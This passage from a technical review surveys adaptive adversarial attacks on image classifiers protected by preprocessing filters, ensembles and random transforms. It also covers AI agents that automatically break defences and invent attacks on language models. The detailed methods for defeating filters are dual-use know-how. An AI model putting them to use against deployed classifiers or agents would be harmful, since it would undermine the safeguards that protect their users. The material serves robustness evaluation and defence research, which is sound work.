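The input transformations of Guo and colleagues were among the six. Some had kept ImageNet accuracy above 60% against perturbations with 1% of the image's L2 norm. Athalye and colleagues attacked JPEG compression and the reduction of colour levels using BPDA with the identity function. When a transformation was also random, they averaged gradients over many draws. At the same perturbation size, accuracy fell to 0% even with the strongest transformation, and the model assigned every image to the class the attacker had chosen.

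PixelDefend, another of the six, cleans each image with a neural network that has learned what natural images look like. The paper called an attack through the whole cleaning process impractical and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. BPDA lowered this to 9% without differentiating the cleaning network.

Later tests of cleaning filters gave similar results. In *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021), filtering the inputs with JPEG compression, total variation minimisation or a form of frequency rounding lowered a classifier's clean accuracy from 78% to between 73% and 74%. After 1,000 steps of BPDA, accuracy was between 0% and 2% with each of the three filters. *ME-Net* (2019) compared several defences that used only preprocessing, and all did poorly under BPDA.

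*A blessing in disguise* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2019) measured more directly how much an attack benefits from including the filters. It studied CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Here the website is the attacker, and the program that reads the letters is the classifier. Such programs often clean the image first. The paper considered one that applies a 3×3 Gaussian blur and then binarisation, which turns every pixel black or white depending on a threshold. The attack differentiated the blur directly and replaced the binarisation with a steep S-shaped curve when computing gradients.

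The table shows how often the program read all the letters correctly after cleaning, with 500 images for each entry.

| CAPTCHA difficulty | No perturbation | Perturbation made without the filters | Perturbation made with the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 68.4% | 0% |
| Medium | 91% | 58% | 0% |
| Hard | 81% | 45% | 4% |

People read the last two kinds of image about equally well (94% for both on the easy CAPTCHAs, and 51% and 49% on the hard ones). Including the filters therefore made the perturbations far more effective without making the letters much harder to read.

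None of these experiments used an opening or a closing. The form of these two filters' derivative is certain, since it follows from their definition, but their weakness against this kind of attack is an inference. It is a fairly safe one because a median filter also copies one input pixel to each output pixel, so He and colleagues faced the same kind of gradient, with zeros and ties. Attackers also overcame binarisation and colour reduction, which are harder to differentiate than an opening. It is unknown how large a perturbation an attacker would need against an opening, compared with an unfiltered network.

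### Why adaptive tests by designers often fall short

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers that included tests against adaptive attackers rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke the thirteen defences in their study, including ME-Net, with existing techniques.

Their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. They began with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and made the attack more complex only when that failed. They advise including every preprocessing step in the attack if at all possible. For an opening filter, that means trying the loop above before anything more elaborate.

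They also found tests in which the attack maximised the wrong quantity. A loss function is useful to an attacker only if a higher loss brings the image closer to being misclassified. Otherwise, even a perfect search for the highest loss can end at an image that the classifier still labels correctly. Better gradients through the filter don't fix this, so an evaluator should try more than one loss function before crediting the filter with any robustness.

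More sophisticated cleaning steps have followed the same pattern. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests had computed the gradients through this process incorrectly. The reported robustness collapsed once they corrected the gradients and sampled the randomness properly.

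### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to its target. AI agents have since begun to do this tuning. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the code of 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 were published with research papers, and the other 24 were simplified versions from a course on evaluating robustness. The agents had to perturb 1,000 images, within a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its clean accuracy.

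The agents followed the steps a human attacker would: get the defence to run on an image, make it differentiable, try FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and then run PGD. The best agent on the published code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13, and PGD on 11.

Preprocessing caused many of the failures. Some defences altered the input with complicated code that the agent couldn't convert into a differentiable form. Others contained a non-differentiable step with no obvious replacement. In one case, the agent invented a gradient that was just the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding an attack. An opening poses neither problem in principle, since two pooling steps reproduce it exactly.

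The results improved within months. In the conference version of the study, Carlini and colleagues reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single agent on published code, based on Claude Opus 4, broke 30%. Agents have become much more capable since then, so they could probably break more of these defences now.

Agents have also started to invent attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they repeatedly proposed, tested and improved attacks on language models, and the resulting attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper recommends this kind of automated research as a minimum standard for testing defences. Image filters are easier to attack in one respect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that algorithms such as PGD reliably break image defences with little compute once someone has written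 the code to adapt them, whereas no automatic method is yet as effective against language models.

### Checks for a sound evaluation

An evaluator should first check that the gradients are correct. Brightening one pixel by a hundredth of a level and measuring the change in the loss gives an independent estimate of the derivative, which should match the exact value wherever there are no ties. BPDA with the identity will fail this test, but it doesn't need to pass because its purpose is to find successful perturbations.

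The evaluation should include several attacks: PGD with the filter's exact derivative, PGD with the identity in place of that derivative, an attack through a soft version of the filter, and perturbations from an attacker unaware of the filter. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Averaging accuracy across the attacks would overstate the filter's robustness. The report should state the loss function, perturbation budget, number of steps, step size and whether the attack starts at a random point, as Ding and colleagues recommend. It should also state the shape and size of the structuring element.

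Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing for lack of useful gradients. One is that an attack with many steps does no better than FGSM. Another is that an attack designed with knowledge of the defence does no better than one designed without it, or than one that uses no gradients. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients, showed this second sign in its designers' own results. Its accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial images made for a different network. A third sign is that a random search of 100,000 or more points finds an adversarial example where PGD found none. *Auto-ART* automates part of this screening, and 92% of the cases it flagged did have misleading gradients.

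The last check is to raise the budget e far beyond realistic values, which should drive robust accuracy to zero. At e = 127.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which an opening or closing leaves unchanged. The classifier then gives every image the same label, so its accuracy is at most 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. At e = 255, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy must be zero as long as the filtered classifier can give more than one label. If measured accuracy levels off above these values, the attack is failing, and its results at smaller budgets are unreliable too.

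## Attacks shaped to pass through the filter

An attacker can beat an opening or closing filter without computing a gradient through it. These filters delete only details narrower than the structuring element, so the attacker can build the perturbation from pieces wide enough to survive. To do this, the attacker needs to know little more than the filter's approximate size.

### Tiles that opening and closing leave intact

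If an image consists of k×k tiles and all the pixels in each tile have the same value, any sequence of openings and closings with a k×k square leaves it unchanged. This is because the square can be placed exactly over the tile containing any given pixel, where no other pixel is darker or brighter.

If the attacker changes a flat region by a constant amount within each tile, the result is a tiled image, and the whole perturbation reaches the classifier. Tiles larger than the structuring element also pass, because the element fits inside them. Tiles of 5×5 pixels pass through 2×2, 3×3 and 5×5 filters, so an attacker who is unsure of the filter size can match the tiles to the largest filter the defender is likely to use.

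On textured parts of a photograph, only some of the perturbation passes through the filter. In the row below, a bright bar crosses the boundary between two three-pixel tiles. The attacker darkens the left tile by 8 levels and brightens the right one by 8. The filter is an opening with a three-pixel element.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (a fixed point) | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
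| Attacked | 92 | 92 | 112 | 128 | 128 | 108 |
| Attacked, after opening | 92 | 92 | 112 | 112 | 112 | 108 |
| Change that reaches the classifier | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | +8 |

Pixels 4 and 5 now form a peak only two pixels wide, so the opening lowers them to 112. The classifier therefore receives them 8 levels darker instead of 8 levels brighter, as the attacker intended. An attacker with a copy of the filter can run it to find such losses, then shift the tile grid or change the affected tiles.

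PGD needs one modification to produce tiles. At each step, the attacker sums the classifier's gradient over all the pixels in a tile and shifts their values by the same amount in the direction of the sum's sign.

### How much freedom the attacker loses

With 2×2 tiles, a CIFAR-10 image keeps 768 of its 3,072 adjustable values, one per colour channel in each tile. It keeps about 300 with 3×3 tiles and 108 with 5×5 tiles, if the leftover pixels at the border join the nearest tile. A 224×224 ImageNet image keeps 3,072 values even with 7×7 tiles, as many as an untiled CIFAR-10 image has.

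The attack weakens less than one would expect from these counts. If the k² gradient entries within a tile were independent, with random signs, the size of their sum would typically grow like k, while the sum of their absolute values would grow like k². The tiled attack would keep about 1/k of the unrestricted attack's first-order effect on the loss, which is half for 2×2 tiles and a fifth for 5×5 tiles. An attack with 2×2 tiles and e = 8 would be about as strong as an unrestricted attack with e = 4. That is probably enough against an ordinary network, since the perturbations that He and colleagues needed for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier averaged only about one level per value.

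The entries of a real gradient are not independent. More of the effect survives when neighbouring entries tend to share a sign, and less when they alternate. Networks are sensitive to some alternating patterns. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) trained a single 3×3 convolution to produce perturbations for any photograph, and it fooled ImageNet networks on 30% to 80% of images. Its weights are about −1 at the centre, +0.8 at the four nearest neighbours and −0.5 at the corners. Changes that alternate like this largely cancel within a tile.

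Experiments with slowly varying perturbations give a better idea of how many values an attacker needs. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) built perturbations from cosine waves and removed the highest-frequency ones. They used ten steps of PGD at 8/255 to attack an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose error rate without an attack was 12.9%.

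| Adjustable values | Tiles that leave as many | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1×1 | 54.6% |
| 768 | 2×2 | 46.4% |
| 192 | 4×4 | 37.0% |
| 48 | 8×8 | 26.5% |

With the 12.9% subtracted, the attack with 768 values keeps about four fifths of its effect against a network trained to resist attacks. These results measure how the number of values changes the attack's effect, but not whether the attack survives a filter. The finest waves among the 768 repeat about every four pixels, and a 3×3 opening would cut off most of their crests.

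On ImageNet, the attacker can give up much more of the frequency range. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) ran a Carlini-Wagner attack on an undefended ResNet-50 using only the lowest frequencies. The last column gives their mean squared errors converted to grey levels.

| Adjustable values | Tiles that leave as many | Attack success | Root-mean-square change |
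|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 1×1 | 100% | 1.3 levels |
| 2,352 | 8×8 | 100% | 2.1 levels |
| 588 | 16×16 | 95.5% | 3.2 levels |
| 147 | 32×32 | 56% | 3.2 levels |

With 2,352 values, the finest waves repeat about every 17 pixels. On a flat region, a 3×3 opening lowers the crests of a horizontal wave of this length by at most 14% of its amplitude and leaves the slopes unchanged. Most of the perturbation would therefore pass through the filter, although it contains no tiles.

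### Smooth perturbations behind a denoiser

*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that produces smooth perturbations directly. The attack blurs the direction of DeepFool's perturbation, moves the image along the blurred direction until a linear estimate puts it on the decision boundary, and repeats both steps until the classifier's answer changes. Ordinary clipping to the valid range of pixel values would roughen the perturbation, so the attack spreads each correction over neighbouring pixels.

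The width of the Gaussian blur, given as its standard deviation, controls how smooth the perturbation is. With a blur of 8.4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 19.3 pixels on ImageNet, the attack still fooled the networks on every test image. With a blur of 32.8 pixels, about the width of a CIFAR-10 image, it succeeded on half of the images. At that width, the perturbation is almost a constant shift of each colour channel, which openings and closings pass unchanged.

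Making a perturbation smooth also makes it larger. With a blur of 2 pixels, the average L2 norm on CIFAR-10 was 1.60, compared with about 0.2 for plain DeepFool and a usual test limit of 0.5. On ImageNet, the norm only about doubled, from 0.25–0.28 to 0.55–0.58. Spread over a whole ImageNet picture, a norm of that size is less than half a grey level per value, so an attacker would have to enlarge the perturbation somewhat to keep rounding from erasing it.

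Dabouei and colleagues also tested the perturbations against defences that the attack did not take into account. One was a neural network trained to remove adversarial noise from CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary iterative gradient attack fooled the protected classifier on 9.3% of images. The smooth attack fooled it on 43.7% with a blur of 1 pixel and on 66.2% with a blur of 5 pixels. The attacks were not held to the same limit on perturbation size, so the smooth attack's advantage may come partly from larger perturbations.

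Sharma and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with the same limit of 16/255 for fine and coarse perturbations. They placed the cleaning steps of the four best defences from the 2017 NeurIPS competition, one of which was a median filter, in front of an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Against perturbations containing only low frequencies, these steps added almost no protection beyond the network's own. This is the closest evidence on how opening and closing would perform, because the attack got past the median filter without taking it into account.

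### Strengthening the perturbation until it survives

In the DeepCAPTCHA test, a person sees a perturbed photograph and picks another photograph of the same kind of object. A program could defeat the test by cleaning the photograph before classifying it. In *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017) found that a 5×5 median filter restored the correct label for 60.81% of ImageNet pictures perturbed with FGSM.

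They then put the filter into a loop:

1. Perturb the photograph in small gradient steps until the network confidently gives a chosen wrong answer.
2. Apply the median filter and classify the result.
3. If the network now recognises the object, increase the step size by 5 levels and return to step 1.

The attack computes the gradient from the unfiltered network and uses the filter only as a check. A perturbation took about one second to compute on average. Osadchy and colleagues tested 1,000 perturbed images with seven filters, including the median, an average, a Gaussian blur and wavelet denoising. None restored more than 0.3% of the correct labels. The attack had checked the perturbations only against the median filter, but they also withstood the other six.

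An attacker could replace the median with an opening by changing one line of code. The loop doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, though, and the noise in the finished images was more noticeable than FGSM's. People still chose the right picture 82.57% of the time, from 8 to 20 options. The experiment shows that a perturbation can survive filtering and leave the photograph recognisable, but it doesn't show that this is possible within a budget of 8/255.

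Recent attacks on other kinds of model show how much the placement of the changes matters. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) perturbs personal photographs to stop people from training deepfake generators on them. Social media sites compress uploaded pictures, so the method puts the perturbation into low- and medium-frequency patterns, which JPEG tends to keep. The structure survived compression at quality 75 and 50, with changes averaging about 6 levels.

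Attacks that aren't designed to survive filtering do worse. *MissClick* (2026) perturbs screenshots so that an AI agent clicks in the wrong place. Its untargeted attack succeeded 75.07% of the time against one model, but less than 21% after either JPEG compression or a 3×3 Gaussian blur. *BadWorld* (2026) attacks models that generate video of a scene. It reports that JPEG compression removed nearly 90% of the damage to imaging quality and to the consistency of the scene's geometry, but only about an eighth of the damage on a third measure, which compares the content of images. The paper still describes its perturbations as hard to neutralise with standard filters.

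### Attacks that query the complete system

Attacks that only query the system account for the filter automatically, because every answer they receive comes from the filter and classifier together. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs only the final label. It starts with a heavily altered image that the system misclassifies, then moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified.

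The paper describes such attacks as more robust to simple defences than attacks based on gradients or scores, but later tests showed that a filter can slow them greatly. Guo, Frank and Weinberger found that the Boundary Attack made no progress against JPEG compression or a reduction to 3 bits per colour. When they restricted its random steps to low frequencies, the attack got past both defences without any information about which one was in use. After 30,000 queries, the average perturbation had fallen to about 8 levels.

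Ordinary decision-based attacks struggle against preprocessing because it maps many different inputs to the same output, as Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) explain in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. Many of the attacker's trial images therefore reach the classifier as the same image, and the attacker learns nothing from those queries. Opening should cause the same problem in flat regions, where it turns different samples of fine random noise into nearly the same image.

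Attackers who know the preprocessing step can avoid this waste. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbations that HopSkipJump, run as an untargeted query attack, needed against an ImageNet classifier. A smaller norm means a stronger attack. Without preprocessing, the average was 3.6.

| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.7 |
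| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels (nearest pixel) | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Reduction to 4 bits per colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Attackers who knew the preprocessing restored the attack to at least full strength against the first four steps. The neural compressor kept some of its protective effect.

The aware attack in this table applies the preprocessing step to each trial image before submitting it. Applying an opening or a closing twice gives the same result as applying it once, so with either filter the classifier would receive exactly the image that the attacker submitted, and the attacker could learn from the output which changes matter. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test either filter, but the method needs only a copy of the filter and a way to pass gradients back through it, and both are easy to get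 for an opening.

One simple method runs an existing attack directly on already processed images. It suits cropping and shrinking better than opening, because any small picture can result from shrinking a larger one, but adding random noise to an opened image usually produces an image that opening changes again. An attacker could avoid this on flat regions by using noise that is constant within each tile.

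### Finding out which filter the system uses

An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing step can often identify it. In the method of Sitawarin and colleagues, the attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one level in one pixel but receive different labels. These images are so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change that reaches the classifier can flip a label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and alters both images in a way that this step would erase. If the labels stay the same through repeated trials, the guess is probably right.

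Against public models on Hugging Face, the method needed 52 queries on average to identify cropping, 70 for the JPEG quality and 632 for an arbitrary resizing step. When the attacker considered only common resizing steps, about 49 queries were enough.

The same test should work for morphological filters. An attacker could add wider and wider bright spots to a flat background until the labels begin to change, then infer the opening's size from that width. Dark spots would reveal a closing in the same way. Because few sizes are plausible, this should take fewer queries than identifying an arbitrary resizing step.

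*Square Attack* (2019) describes a query attack that needs the class scores and makes changes that already resemble tiles. At each step it picks a square at a random position, shifts all its pixels by the same colour, and keeps the change if the scores move in the right direction. Large squares on flat regions pass through a small opening. However, the attack begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and a 3×3 opening deletes isolated bright stripes of that width. An attacker who suspects a filter could begin with wider stripes and set a minimum size for the squares.

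*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* studies classifiers that shrink a picture before classifying it, some of which also have a defence against attacks on the shrinking step. Its query attack targets the shrinking, the defence and the classifier together, and the paper reports that most of these defences were ineffective.

### Transfer from a filtered substitute

If querying the target many times is impractical, the attacker can put an opening in front of a substitute network, run PGD through both, and send the resulting image to the target. The perturbation then has to work despite any differences between the two filters and between the two networks.

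An attacker who has to guess the filter's size is safer guessing too large than too small, because on flat regions, changes wide enough to survive a large opening also survive a smaller one. The attacker should therefore use the largest plausible filter in the substitute model.

No published experiment seems to have tested this with openings. DeepCAPTCHA comes closest, since its images had to fool one network both with and without a median filter. Three other networks classified 0% to 0.1% of them correctly, compared with 55.6% to 60.5% of the clean photographs. These networks had no filter in front, so DeepCAPTCHA tested a change of network and a change of filter only separately.

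Smoothness also seems to help perturbations transfer, though modestly. For pairs of different ImageNet networks, Dabouei and colleagues report that 9% to 15% of unsmoothed perturbations made for one network fooled the other, with changes of up to 16 levels. With a blur of 10 pixels, 15% to 23% did.

### Whether a larger filter helps the defender

A larger structuring element can force the attacker into coarser changes, which people often notice more easily. At 16/255, Sharma and colleagues could see their slow waves in the photographs, but not ordinary perturbations of the same size. Tiles may be even more conspicuous, because with e = 8 the brightness can jump by 16 levels along a straight boundary. The subtlest attacks also tend to be the easiest to remove, and *AdvAD* (2025) predicts this for its own variant with the smallest perturbations.

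Coarse changes are visible only if they alter the pixel values enough. The waves in the ImageNet experiment by Guo, Frank and Weinberger averaged 2 to 3 levels and were imperceptible. An attacker can also make a smooth perturbation look like a shadow. In an automated system, such as one that screens uploads, a person may never look at the image. The attacker also doesn't have to submit coarse changes, because the opening itself widens suitably spaced dark pixels into solid areas.

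The loss of image detail is a more serious problem for the defender. On ImageNet, an attacker limited to the number of values that 8×8 tiles allow still succeeded every time. Success fell to 56% at the equivalent of 32×32 tiles, but a filter that imposed this limit would delete every bright or dark detail narrower than a seventh of the picture, including the legs and eyes of many animals. On CIFAR-10, an 8×8 filter would delete everything narrower than a quarter of the picture, yet an attacker with the matching 48 values still doubled the error rate of an adversarially trained network.

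Even moderate filtering can greatly reduce accuracy on unattacked images. In *DRIFT* (2025), a ResNet on ImageNet-type images kept 44.97% clean accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 50, compared with 84.66% for the paper's own defence. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested input filters on AI systems that control simulated machines from camera images. Median filtering and JPEG compression recovered the most performance when the attacker ignored them, but lost more of that benefit than added noise did when the attacker adapted. In a task where the system balances a thin pole on a cart, filtering could also blur the pole, and a large opening would delete a bright pole completely.

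## Random filters, ensembles and filters combined with other defences

An attacker who knows the filter can design a perturbation to get past it. Defenders have tried to make this harder by picking a filter at random for each image, by combining the votes of many classifiers with filtered inputs, and by using a filter together with noise or adversarial training. Most of these experiments used filters other than opening and closing.

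### Choosing the filter at random

Suppose a defender randomly chooses a 2×2, 3×3 or 5×5 square for each image and whether to apply opening or closing first. The attacker knows the six possible filters but not which one will run.

Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), an attack devised by Anish Athalye and three colleagues, looks for a perturbation that works on average over the random choices. It changes PGD as follows:

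1. Draw n filters with the same probabilities as the defender.
2. Apply each filter to the current image x′, run the classifier on the n results, and compute a gradient at the unfiltered pixels for each.
3. Average the n gradients.
4. Move every pixel value one step in the direction of the average's sign, and clip the image to the budget.
5. Draw new filters and repeat.

The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients, so the estimate is right on average. Its random error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of draws, so four times as many draws halve it.

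With only six filters, the attacker doesn't need to sample, because they can compute all six gradients at every step with six times the computation of an ordinary attack. They don't need to average over the filters for perturbations that pass through all six, such as 5×5 tiles on a flat region or any perturbation on a steep enough ramp.

Papernot and colleagues reported at NeurIPS 2022 that most random preprocessing defences have too little randomness to stop even standard PGD. Average accuracy also hides how vulnerable random defences are to repeated attempts. If an image fools half of the possible filters, an attacker who submits it three times has a 7/8 chance of succeeding at least once.

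### The Barrage of Random Transforms

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) describes BaRT, a defence that uses far more randomness. BaRT has 25 image transformations, including noise and reduced colour precision, and applies up to ten of them to each image in random order and with random settings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of possible sequences as n!/(n − k)! for k transformations out of n. For ten out of 25, that is about 12 trillion, not counting the random settings.

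NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives the results on ImageNet:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% |
| Inception v3 | 78% | 0.7% |
| Inception v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% |

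Raff and colleagues could reliably defeat each transformation on its own, but their targeted attacks never succeeded against ten combined. The attacks used BPDA and EOT with up to 40 draws. They claimed a 24-fold improvement over earlier work, from 1.5% to 36%. The 1.5% comes from an early attempt at adversarial training on ImageNet, and later networks have done much better.

BaRT's robustness depended on how the attacker computed the gradients. Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient in the attack. They didn't release their code, so Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt the defence for *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022). They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where its clean accuracy was 88.10%. The table shows its accuracy under 40 steps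 of PGD with EOT at 16/255.

| Gradient used in the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.32% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.49% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.24% |

Attacks that used the imitation networks did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. Each output pixel of these networks depended only on inputs up to 11 pixels away, so they couldn't reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further. Their errors also built up over ten transformations in a row. Opening and closing have exact gradients at almost every image, so an attacker facing a random sequence of them would not need imitations.

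Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type. They used 33 transformations with usable gradients and tuned the settings automatically for robustness. The transformations included a median filter of random size but not opening or closing. The defence averaged the classifier's outputs over 20 random draws.

| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette (16/255) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (8/255) |
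|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| Improved EOT | 6.34% | 29.91% |

AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, which one lucky draw may have caused. The improved attack averages the class scores over ten draws before computing the loss and carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, which smooths the noise in the gradients. It needed more than a thousand steps to approach its full effect.

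One of Sitawarin and colleagues' changes was to fix the order of operations within each attack step and shuffle it only between steps. When every draw within a step used a different order, the gradients varied so much that their average was unreliable. This change alone reduced accuracy under ordinary EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%. Shuffling the operations had mainly slowed the attack's convergence, and an opening and a closing can be applied in only two orders.

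BaRT did keep some robustness on CIFAR-10. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a figure of 29% and counts it among the few defences that hold up against attacks tailored to them. However, in the comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues, two adversarially trained networks without random transformations scored 45.30% and 46.89%, with about the same clean accuracy.

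### A claim that random preprocessing resists BPDA

BPDA with the identity assumes that the filtered image resembles the original. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) tried to break this assumption in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*. They wanted preprocessing that is random, has no usable derivative, and changes the pixels a great deal without changing the classifier's answer. Their method compresses the image with a modified form of JPEG, then divides it into a grid and stretches or squeezes the cells by random amounts.

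Tests of the defence used 100 ImageNet photographs and allowed root-mean-square changes of up to about 13 levels. BPDA combined with EOT reached the attacker's chosen class on only 7% of the images.

Qiu and colleagues also describe a successful attack on their own defence. It applies EOT to the random distortion alone, then checks whether each result still works after the compression. The success rate was 40% after 50 rounds and 90% after 10,000 rounds, which took about 20 hours. They consider this too much computation to be practical. When they compressed each image three times instead of once, the success rate didn't reach 50% within 10,000 rounds.

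The 7% figure is probably low more because the attack used a poorly chosen gradient than because the defence is robust. Moving pixels around has an exact derivative, and JPEG's rounding step has smooth approximations. A better attack would use both, much like the mixture of gradients that worked best against BaRT.

Opening and closing are poorly suited to this defence because they usually change a photograph only slightly, and repeating either one has no further effect.

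### Letting filtered classifiers vote

In 2017, He and colleagues defeated feature squeezing in a paper whose title ends with "Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong". In *ATHENA*, Meng and colleagues directly challenged that conclusion, arguing that many varied transformations could succeed together where a few had failed. An attacker has to fool most of the ensemble's classifiers with one perturbation, and a perturbation that still works after rotation may not work after compression.

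The ensemble test used 22 CIFAR-100 classifiers and took the class with the most votes as the final answer. About 22 transformations in the paper's list have an asterisk, including opening and closing, so both were probably part of the ensemble.

The greedy attack requires knowledge of every classifier. It picks one that still classifies the image correctly, computes an FGSM perturbation against it with e = 0.01 (about 2.6 levels on the 0–255 scale), and adds the perturbation to the image. It then checks which classifiers the new image fools, removes them from the list and picks another. The attack stops when it has fooled enough classifiers or when the next step would exceed the allowed L2 change relative to the image.

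| Largest normalised L2 change | Images that fooled the vote (of 500) | Classifiers fooled per image, on average | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4% | About 1 of 22 | Under 2 seconds |
| 0.275 | 71.8% | About 18 of 22 | 34 seconds |

A typical photograph has a root-mean-square pixel value of roughly half the full range, so a normalised change of 0.05 is about 6 levels per value. That is nearly three times the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 images, which are the same size. A change of 0.275 is about 35 levels and easy to see. On handwritten digits, a separate detector caught 89.8% of the perturbed images.

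The 7.4% looks very good for the defence, but the attack was weak. Each step considers only one classifier and can undo progress against the others. The attack also uses FGSM instead of PGD. A stronger attack would add up the losses of all 22 classifiers and run PGD on the total, though each step would take about 22 times as much computation as a step against one classifier. The 7.4% is therefore only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve within that perturbation budget.

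Meng and colleagues also ran an EOT-based attack against an ensemble that averages the classifiers' outputs. For each classifier known to the attacker, the attack averaged over up to 500 random transformations, each combining a rotation of up to 20 degrees, added noise and a shift of up to 25% of the image's width or height. The attack became more successful as the attacker knew more classifiers, without needing larger perturbations.

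This test was not fully adaptive. Each classifier always applies the same kind of transformation, so the ensemble isn't random and the attacker doesn't need random rotations and shifts. These force the perturbation to survive changes that the defence never makes. An attack designed for this ensemble would send the image through each classifier's own transformation and average the 22 gradients. It would use the exact derivative for opening and closing, and BPDA where no derivative exists.

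A smaller ensemble of 12 classifiers was more effective against query attacks. HopSkipJump, which uses only the final label, produced perturbations 1.4 to 16 times as large as it did against the undefended network, depending on the number of queries. The ensemble was less effective against transferred perturbations. At e = 0.05, images made with a substitute network fooled it 60.24% of the time, compared with 72.24% for the undefended network.

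An ensemble that used only openings and closings would have less variety than this. On flat regions, all the classifiers would receive the same wide tiles, so they could disagree only because their networks' weights differ. The ensemble's memory and computing needs also grow in proportion to the number of classifiers.

### Adding noise to a filter

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, tested a bilateral filter and noise, separately and together. The filter averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving more weight to those close to it in position and colour, so it smooths texture but keeps edges. The noise is large, with a standard deviation of about 46 levels. They applied the filter and the noise during training and at test time.

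The paper's theory predicts that filtering and added noise complement each other. A filter pulls a perturbed image back towards natural images, so it fails when the classifier's errors lie very close to the original image. Noise moves the image in a random direction, so it fails when the errors fill a thick region around the attacked image. The proof assumes an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them. An opening doesn't meet this condition because it does not shrink a uniform brightening.

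The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small standard network. Both attacks use a budget of about 8/255, and the EOT attack averages two draws per step.

| Preprocessing | Clean | PGD variant | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |

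The filter adds one percentage point on its own and about seven when combined with the noise. But two draws are very few for noise of this size. Sitawarin and colleagues needed ten draws and hundreds of steps to break a random defence, so some of the seven points may come from a noisier gradient.

On a ten-class set of larger ImageNet photographs, the filter helped much more on its own but added little when combined with noise. Under EOT at about 4/255, the filter alone raised accuracy from 11.5% to 28.1%. Noise alone gave 36.1%, noise followed by the filter 37.1%, and the filter followed by noise 39.1%. Repeated runs varied by two to three points, so the three results with noise are hard to tell apart.

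Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defence, which they call TABPDA. It leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the bilateral filter alone. They reason that the noise averages to zero, so the filtered noise-free image is the average output of the whole preprocessor. This would be correct for a filter with fixed weights, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the pixel values, so the average of many filtered noisy copies generally differs from the filtered noise-free image.

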